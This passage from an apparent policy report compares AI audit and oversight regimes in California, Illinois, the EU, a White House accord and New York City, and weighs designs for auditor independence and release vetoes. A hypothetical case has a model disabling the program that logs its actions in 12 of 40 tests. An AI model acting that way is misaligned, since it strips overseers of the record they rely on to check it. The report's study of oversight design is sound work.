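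The order also gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law: auditors stationed inside frontier developers, independent verification of the safety documents developers file, wider reporting of incidents, and an emergency shutdown mechanism. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The bill would also have required yearly independent audits.

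Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Four experts advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who has long argued that governments should license private regulators. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under the recommendations, the state would set the baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build more capable AI.

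Several recommendations would fill gaps in the two September laws. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any without enough independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would also consider assigning developers their auditors, a step that was also part of the reform in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and existing whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

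A less obvious proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spend it on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. That would make audits more expensive, and the money would not go toward auditing. A charge on developers' revenue would raise funds without giving them a reason to buy smaller audits.

None of this is law. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The group considered only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. It did not consider discrimination, job losses or harm to children, although its members argue that a system of accredited auditors would make such harms easier to assess later.

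### Illinois requires audits, Virginia studies them

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year starting in 2028, a requirement California has so far avoided. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, the act also sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the audit results. Developers must also publish and update a framework for catastrophic risks and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model.

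The Illinois act requires audits but sets only a thin standard for auditors' qualifications. California has no audit requirement, though it does regulate auditors. A developer that must buy an audit every year but can choose almost anyone to do it will be tempted to pick a lenient auditor. Publication offers some protection, since outsiders can criticise a thin report.

Developers large enough to be covered by the Illinois act also operate in California, so one auditor may work under both laws. If the audit also covers the controls that California law requires, the auditor would need to be on California's register from 2029 and could lose its place for bad work. This would unintentionally give Illinois some of the discipline over auditors that its own law lacks.

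Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent auditors and to recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider that legislation in early 2027.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits":

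1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

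The last layer resembles the committees of independent directors that oversee auditors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It is the most promising part because the auditor's report would reach directors, not only the managers responsible for the problem. Under that act, the committee would also hire the auditor and set its fee, but the accord's published wording does not provide for either.

The accord also has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law, names no common auditor and sets no testing method. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and accept that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. Nothing in the four layers gives an auditor a right to particular documents, lets it publish, or protects it from dismissal.

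Courts might still enforce parts of the accord indirectly. A company that falsely tells the public it follows the four steps could face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, as OpenAI already does in California. The accord's wording is loose enough that companies can reduce this risk by promising little.

On 3 December officials met the companies and announced dates. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and the companies are to announce how they will introduce the technical controls. The White House statement calls this announcement a roadmap and timeline, so the controls may come much later. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their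 controls, and they "will aim" to have had their board committees review compliance with the accord.

Oddly, companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The standards are internal, so an auditor may only be checking a company against its own rules. That can still be useful, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed, but a company with lax rules could pass easily. It is unclear whether existing arrangements, such as OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, would satisfy the pledge.

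Congress has considered a much stronger measure, the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026 that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development. It had not become law when California's panel reported in November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and has since been elected to the House, has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there, according to CalMatters, but Trump could veto any such bill.

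### The European Union

The European Union gives a public authority more power over AI developers than any American law now in force. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These rules are most demanding for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the Union. The main powers are:

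- to demand documents and information from the developer
- to evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, and to require access to it, including its source code
- to require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- to have the Commission impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An expert who evaluates a model for the AI Office therefore has a right of access backed by fines, and reports to a regulator that can take the model off the European market. Neither METR nor any other evaluator working by agreement has this backing. The office may choose not to use its powers, and by December 2026 it had held them for only four months, too little time to judge how it will behave.

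Most outside evaluation in Europe will probably follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in other ways. The code's safety chapter requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

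Both exceptions make sense, since repeated tests of minor updates waste evaluators' time. But the developer first judges whether either applies, and the shortage of evaluators makes the second exception easy to invoke. The developer also chooses the evaluator. The AI Office can question these decisions afterwards, but the code creates no body to register or discipline evaluators.

The AI Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The office, which has power over developers, may then open an evaluation but does not have to. The panel has no such power itself, but it can ask the Commission to demand information that it needs from a developer for its work.

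The AI Office also answers to other EU institutions. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, though that is far too drastic a response to one bad decision about a model. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the office about the model's developer.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

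Europe's rules and the American audit laws are too new to have a record, but New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has one. The law covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

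The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratios but doesn't require it to stop using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer that breaks Local Law 144 can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

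In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested whether employers were publishing the required documents. A team of 155 students checked 391 employers, searching much as a job applicant would, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The study could not show that the other employers had broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published no audit uses no such tool, has decided that its managers' opinions count for more, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

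Nearly all the audits researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose audit went badly could also conclude that the law did not apply to its tool and publish nothing. The published audits may therefore overrepresent favorable results. If so, a reader who saw only those audits would think hiring software in New York was fairer than it is.

Local Law 144 did not work much better for the auditors. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors struggled to get the data they needed, and that people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law requires auditors to be independent of the tool and its makers, but it does not license them or give the city a way to discipline them.

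The city's enforcement depended on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

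Some of these failures are less likely with frontier developers. New York has many employers, and outsiders don't know what software they use, whereas there are few frontier developers and regulators know who they are. SB 53 also identifies them mainly by training compute and revenue, which are harder to dispute than how much weight a manager gives to a score. But frontier developers still have some discretion, for example through the exceptions in the European code.

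California's register of auditors also relies on complaints. The comptroller's staff found many more possible violations when they rechecked the same companies, which suggests that relying on complaints might miss some.

### The instruments compared

Legislators have most neglected the 2022 recommendation to involve the people an AI system is likely to harm. Some of these laws let the public complain or read a summary, but none lets affected people help choose auditors or decide what the auditors examine.

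| | Auditor's access | Publication | Power to stop a model or tool | Who can discipline the auditor | Public say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | No right; the report must list gaps | None required; the report goes to the developer | None | The state agency, by removal or loss of designation; the accountancy board for accountants | Anyone may report an auditor |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit required; details not reported | Required | None reported | Not reported | Not reported |
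| White House accord | Left to each company | None required | None | Nobody outside the company | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not reported | Not reported | Commerce secretary may suspend development | Not reported | Not reported |
| EU AI Act and code | By right for the AI Office and its experts; otherwise from the developer | Summaries in some cases | AI Office may restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Nobody specific for evaluators the developer chooses | Companies that build on a model may complain |
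| New York City, Local Law 144 | Whatever the employer or vendor supplies | Summary on the employer's website | An employer may not use an unaudited tool; a bad result stops nothing | Nobody | Anyone may complain to the city |

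## Design options and what the evidence says about each

The designers of an oversight body have to decide who chooses and pays it, what it may do, whom it answers to, and who represents the public. These decisions affect one another. For example, the power to block a release is of little use to an auditor that the developer can replace.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the overseer

Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. The fullest defence of this practice is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The forum, an association of AI developers, argues that developers should decide when outside tests would be most informative and how deep they should go, because internal teams know their systems best and few outside organisations can do rigorous work. This approach costs little and works well if the developer wants to find faults, but it works badly when a finding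 would delay a release. The experiment in Gujarat and the history of bond ratings suggest that companies that choose or pay their own checkers get lenient ones.

A company can also strengthen its own checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes a permanent audit team that reports directly to the board. The company could employ the whole team, outsource it, or appoint an internal head who hires outside specialists. Employees can examine secret material with less risk of a leak, but they are less independent. Such a team can't replace outside auditors, but it would give part-time directors, such as those on OpenAI's safety committee, information that has not passed through management.

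Koivula and Tlaie would stop developers from choosing their own assessors. Each leading company would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel. The main weakness is that the proposal doesn't compel companies to contribute, so a company that disliked its results could stop paying, as Meta can with its Oversight Board.

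A compulsory levy would solve that problem, and American listed companies already pay one to support the accounting oversight board. Brundage and colleagues list levies as one alternative, along with payment by insurers, a regulator's fund or business customers, but they recommend none of these yet because there is so little evidence. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer can lose only what its policy covers, so it has little financial reason to look for risks that could cause many times more damage.

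Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, six companies are to hire auditors of their own choosing by the same date.

Random assignment prevents developers from choosing their auditors, and it was part of the successful reform in Gujarat. California's expert group wants the state to consider assigning auditors, though not necessarily at random. A lottery is less effective when few auditors are qualified. If only two teams can test a model's biological capabilities, the developer knows it will get one of them, and both have reason to stay on good terms with it. A lottery would probably help only if someone other than the developer also paid the auditors and guaranteed their access.

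The state could also audit AI systems itself. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision would handle security and governance audits, and tests that need only ordinary access to the model. They argue that public bodies are more independent than private firms but less flexible, and that independence matters more when an error could harm outsiders and the evidence is secret or hard to verify. Large jurisdictions might need hundreds of public employees for this, by a rough estimate based on other industries.

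But a government isn't automatically independent. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) criticises a plan to have intelligence agencies review models before release, because industry executives would help design the review and it might not block any models. Hatheway also notes that the federal testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. He would prefer a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits with their own computers and stable funding. That would bring in more points of view, but the institutes would still need a legal right to examine the models.

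### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, divide the work between the state and private firms in a different way. Gillian Hadfield later advised California's governor, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as high confidence that terrorists could not use a model to help them make certain toxins.
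2. It licenses several private regulators whose methods achieve that outcome.
3. Every developer must hire one of them and obey its rules, but may switch to another.
4. The government checks the results, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

The private regulators would compete on price and convenience but not on safety, because all of them would have to achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract engineers and investors whom governments cannot. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this idea and expresses the hope that competing private bodies would discover new ways to use AI in regulation.

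The proposal also responds to what Hadfield and Clark call a "democratic deficit". Governments often leave technical details to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of industry employees. That worked for steam boilers because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions, but people disagree about what makes an algorithm fair, and engineers have no better claim than anyone else to decide it. Under the proposal, elected governments would set the goal and private regulators would decide only how to reach it.

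This approach is hard to apply to rare disasters. A government can count self-driving car accidents every month and use the counts to compare the firms that regulate the cars. If no frontier model causes a catastrophe for five years, the count is zero for strict and lenient regulators alike. Regulators could then start competing on leniency instead of price, as New York's emissions garages did. To prevent this, the government would have to test models itself, which would require many of the experts that the private market was supposed to supply. There may also be too few frontier developers to keep several private regulators in business.

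*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows that how governments reward private regulators matters too. In the paper's model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, and AI companies see its decision before deciding whether to cut corners. Suppose good detection costs the regulator $1 million per company and the government pays $5 million for each unsafe company it catches. If companies behave safely whenever detection is good, a regulator that invests catches nobody and loses $1 million per company. One that doesn't invest also catches nobody but breaks even, so regulators don't invest and companies keep cutting corners.

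Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator every time unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour. A good regulator then earns $4 million. A poor one earns $5 million if its failure goes unnoticed and nothing if it is discovered. If the government discovers a share q of these failures, the poor regulator earns $5(1 − q) million on average, so good detection is more profitable when q is above 20%. In general, the payment multiplied by q must exceed the cost of good detection. This again requires a government that can recognise a missed danger. Bova and colleagues also warn that generous payments can lead to over-regulation, where companies slow down even though the risk is low.

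### Independence rules and experts with shares

Individual auditors can have ties to a developer no matter who pays their employer. Brundage and colleagues propose rules like those in financial auditing and European aviation certification. An auditor should have no direct financial stake in the company, should not depend on it for a large part of its revenue, and should keep audits strictly separate from consulting. People who move from an auditor to a developer, or the reverse, should observe a waiting period first.

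Rules that limit an auditor's dependence on one client are hard to apply in a field with so few frontier developers. In other industries, regulators often worry once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, unless auditors also take on other work.

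Shares are a harder problem because many of the people who understand frontier models own equity in the companies that make them. Several of those companies are private, so former employees can't easily sell. Excluding these people could leave too few qualified auditors, but an auditor with $5 million in a developer's shares would lose money by stopping its next release.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit but let other team members hold it if they disclose it. If a long waiting period would exclude too many recent employees, those employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. But the lead auditor could end up merely signing what a conflicted specialist wrote. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally may help, since research on financial audits suggests that this improves the quality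 of the audit.

Disclosing a conflict of interest to readers does not remove it. The ban on shares also covers only the company under audit, but a specialist with shares in a rival might gain from a harsh report. A stricter rule would ban shares in any frontier developer and require developers to buy back departing employees' shares at a price set by an outsider. That would cost the developers money, but it would free some of the best-qualified people to audit them.

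### What the overseer may do

Each power in this table has a precedent or a serious proposal behind it.

| Power | Where it exists or who proposes it | Evidence | Main cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See internal records and models by right | The EU's AI Office and its experts | Boeing and PIP misled checkers who had formal power but saw too little | Secure facilities and staff time | Secrets may leak |
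| Publish without approval | METR at Anthropic | Weak alone: New York's hiring law and Uganda's report cards changed little | Disputes over redaction | Attackers may exploit an unfixed flaw |
| Demand a written reply | The US transport safety board; Meta's Oversight Board | Both report high rates of adoption, by their own count | Small | The company can reply and carry on |
| Report to a regulator | California's experts would have developers report incidents within 48 hours | Accurate audits in Gujarat mattered because the regulator punished the worst polluters | A competent regulator | Engineers may become guarded |
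| Delay a release | OpenAI's safety committee | Two known formal delays, with no details | Lost revenue and later benefits to users | Rivals may gain |
| Stop a release | The EU's AI Office; the FRONTIER Act | Senegal's councils had a veto and rarely dared to use it | The largest loss if the finding is wrong | Mistakes bind everyone |

The first four powers cost much less than the last two, and an overseer without them is unlikely to use the last two well. Granting those four first makes sense if there is a regulator to receive the reports.

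### How much confidence an audit deserves

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem, even if one spent four days with a chatbot and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
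| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company conceals; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, training logs and past incidents, and interviews across several teams | Careless practice; test results that the company picked because they looked good | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
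| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, staff and safety-related messages, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separately chosen teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

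The level measures confidence in the conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company is unsafe. Higher levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well protected but miss that the company's own researchers use a more dangerous model with fewer safeguards.

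In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. With enough investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 is mainly for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other may cheat. By these descriptions, METR's work at Anthropic probably amounts to AAL-2 with some of the access of AAL-3. SecureBio's four days with Astra would fall short of AAL-1.

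The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is small for a company that spends tens of billions. The lower end of Koivula and Tlaie's contribution would buy about ten AAL-2 audits. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers, since access and qualified staff are scarcer. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

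### Whom the overseer answers to

An overseer can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and most ways of holding it accountable correct one of these errors much better than the other.

The developer's right to appeal corrects false alarms but not leniency, since no developer will appeal because its auditor was too lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes over access, redaction and findings, as long as it does not delay the audit. American mining has a stronger version, in which an inspector can order miners out of a dangerous area at once and the order stays in force while the operator contests it before an independent commission.

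Someone else has to check an auditor's work to catch dangers the auditor missed. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and it could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It would be a nonprofit so that it could pay staff more than a government does, and governments would approve its standards. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove its board, which would make it harder for any one of them to capture it. That arrangement might have protected the American accounting board from some of its recent upheaval, though it is hard to imagine the US government giving other governments a say over American companies.

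Peer review is cheaper because auditors already have the expertise to check one another. American accounting firms relied on it before 2002, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Firms that will soon be reviewed themselves have a reason to be lenient. Peer review is probably better for improving audit methods than for disciplining auditors.

Liability lets victims sue an auditor that missed a danger. But a lawsuit comes too late to prevent the harm, and most AI auditors are too small to pay for a large harm. Brundage and colleagues fear that liability would make auditors refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where audits matter most. A developer could also sue an auditor whose honest report lowered the developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors, but they want victims to still have someone they can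 sue. One way to do that would be to keep the developer fully liable and make the auditor liable only for dishonesty or gross carelessness.

Publishing the reasons for a decision takes little extra work and helps guard against decisions that are too lenient or too harsh, because outsiders can criticise both. It helps less if the developer can redact the evidence.

Fixed terms protect an overseer from dismissal for an unwelcome finding, and a single long term also removes the incentive to seek reappointment. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves one ten-year term, and the government cannot dismiss him without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. In the United States, fixed terms now give less protection because the Supreme Court has expanded the president's power to dismiss officials. An audit office under Congress might be outside that power, as the Government Accountability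 Office is. But the Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so such an office could investigate and report but probably could not stop the release of an AI model.

### Who speaks for the public

Developers will contest only harsh findings, so the public needs someone who can contest lenient ones. Many American states already pay an advocate to argue for households when an electricity company asks its regulator for higher prices. In AI oversight, a similar advocate could read confidential audit reports, question the auditor and appeal a decision to allow a release. The accounting board's investor advocate had a weaker version of this role. An advocate could delay releases with weak appeals, so the law would have to set short deadlines and let the appeal body reject them quickly.

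Reserved seats on an oversight board are simpler. Brundage and colleagues want people from outside the AI and auditing industries to hold a large share of the seats on their auditing board, and Koivula and Tlaie want civil society to advise the nonprofit that runs their fund. But a seat does not give its holder much influence. Hadfield and Clark note that large companies can pay employees to work full-time on technical standards, which public interest groups usually can't afford. Public members would need paid staff and a selection process that both the public and the companies accept. Google's council collapsed because the company alone had decided who would sit on it.

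Citizens' assemblies avoid this dispute by choosing members at random. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. It recommended legalising abortion in most circumstances, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change that made this possible. An assembly could also consider how much risk the public should accept in return for new medicines. It would take months, so it could not deal with a flaw found just before a release. The assembly also disbands afterwards, and nobody can vote its members out for bad advice.

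Only elected bodies both claim to represent the public and can be voted out by it. A legislature can set acceptable levels of risk, question the regulator every year and change its powers. This option is closest to what Ribot recommends for local government. But politicians can press a regulator to favour a national champion, and people abroad cannot vote them out.

These options can be combined if each is used for a different decision. An assembly could recommend how much risk is acceptable, the legislature could adopt or amend the recommendation, and experts could then judge whether a particular model stays within the adopted limit.

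### One disagreement under three designs

Suppose a company called Alder plans to release a model on Monday. On the Wednesday before, an evaluator called Birch reports a serious flaw. In 12 of 40 tests, the model switched off the program that records its actions and continued its task. Alder replies that Birch left open a setting that no customer would.

Birch thinks there is a 30% chance that the flaw will cause serious harm, and Alder thinks 3%. They agree that the harm would cost $500 million, and that a four-week delay would allow a complete fix and cost Alder $40 million. For society as a whole, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 40/500, or 8%. But if Alder would pay only a tenth of the damage, and its customers and strangers would bear the rest, Alder saves money by waiting only if the chance is above 40/50, or 80%. Alder could therefore accept Birch's estimate of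 30% and still expect to save money by releasing without the fix.

If Birch can only advise, it sends its report to Alder's safety team, and Alder's chief executive decides what to do. He has the best information, including the company's private test results, but also the strongest reason to discount the warning. Birch may publish its findings only after Alder has had time to fix the flaw and remove confidential details, so customers will probably already be using the model when they read about the flaw.

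In the second design, the law requires Birch to tell a regulator the same day. The regulator demands the test records and reruns the tests with the settings customers will use, which is what the two sides disagree about. By Sunday it can allow the release, allow it without the risky features, or suspend it. The law must also set out what happens if the regulator has not decided by then. If the release goes ahead by default, a slow regulator can only advise, but if the release has to wait, an understaffed regulator delays everyone.

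In the third, Alder cannot release the model without Birch's signature, and Birch refuses to sign. On Thursday Alder appeals to a panel of one judge and two specialists who hold no shares in any AI developer. The veto stays in force while the panel has ten days to hear both sides and order one further test. If Birch was wrong to refuse, the release is delayed by about a week.

| | Advice only | Report to a regulator | Auditor's veto with appeal |
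|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Alder's chief executive | The regulator | Birch, then the panel |
| On what information | Birch's report and everything Alder knows | Birch's report, Alder's reply and records the regulator demands | What both sides present, plus one new test |
| Who answers if the release causes harm | Alder, to its victims in court | Alder in court; the regulator's head, to the legislature | Alder in court; Birch, to whoever licenses it, if it signed; the panel, through its published reasons, if it overruled Birch |
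| Who answers if the delay was unnecessary | Alder's management, to shareholders | The regulator, to a court and the legislature | Birch, to whoever licenses it; the panel too if it upheld the veto |

A short suspension to repeat the test is easier to justify than a long one. One week would cost Alder about $10 million, while the expected harm is $15 million even by Alder's estimate of 3%. If the new test would reliably settle the question, the suspension is worth its cost, even allowing for the cost of a fix. The regulator and the panel can require the suspension, but an adviser can only ask for it.

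The regulator seems best placed to make the final decision if it has enough competent staff, because it can compel evidence and is accountable to elected politicians. The auditor's veto suits a country that has good auditors but no such regulator. It also depends more on who chose Birch. If Alder did, and can replace Birch next year, Birch may never report the flaw, leaving nothing to appeal. The two designs combine well. An auditor could impose a hold of a week or two, after which the regulator would have to decide.

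### Objections to strong powers

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days, so a two-week hold would take up about an eighth of the interval. It would also postpone any benefits from the model. Auditors who work inside the company during training can raise most problems long before the release date, which leaves fewer for the last week. If the same rules apply to every developer in a country, a company also loses less ground to domestic rivals during a hold, but shared domestic rules don't help it against foreign ones.

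A body that can stop any release is also an obvious target for capture, by companies or by a government that wants to favour or punish one of them. Capture is harder if an evaluator finds the flaw, a regulator decides what to do and a court can review the decision, because anyone who wants a particular outcome has to influence more people. But each body can then blame the others for a mistake. Publishing the reasons for each decision helps, because it shows what each body knew at the time.

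Expertise is the hardest constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations that specialise in safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public auditors, which could take most of those people. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new PhDs in AI go straight to the private sector. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, to work as auditors part-time. Governments could also reserve the strongest powers for the few most capable models. Neither measure would solve the shortage quickly, so if a power to stop releases came into force next year, decisions to use it would depend partly on the judgement of inexperienced people.

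Auditors may also become too cautious if they face a penalty for missing a dangerous model but none for blocking a safe one. A regulator can correct this by testing auditors with safe models as well as faulty ones and by publishing how often appeals overturn each auditor's vetoes. Evidence from American accounting firms is mildly encouraging, since those that inspectors criticised do not seem to have simply become harsher with every client.

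The opposite failure is just as likely when an auditor's only power is a veto. If blocking a release would cost its client $40 million, it may approve a model it has real doubts about. The auditor would be willing to use a lesser power, such as ordering a short hold or permitting release without one feature.
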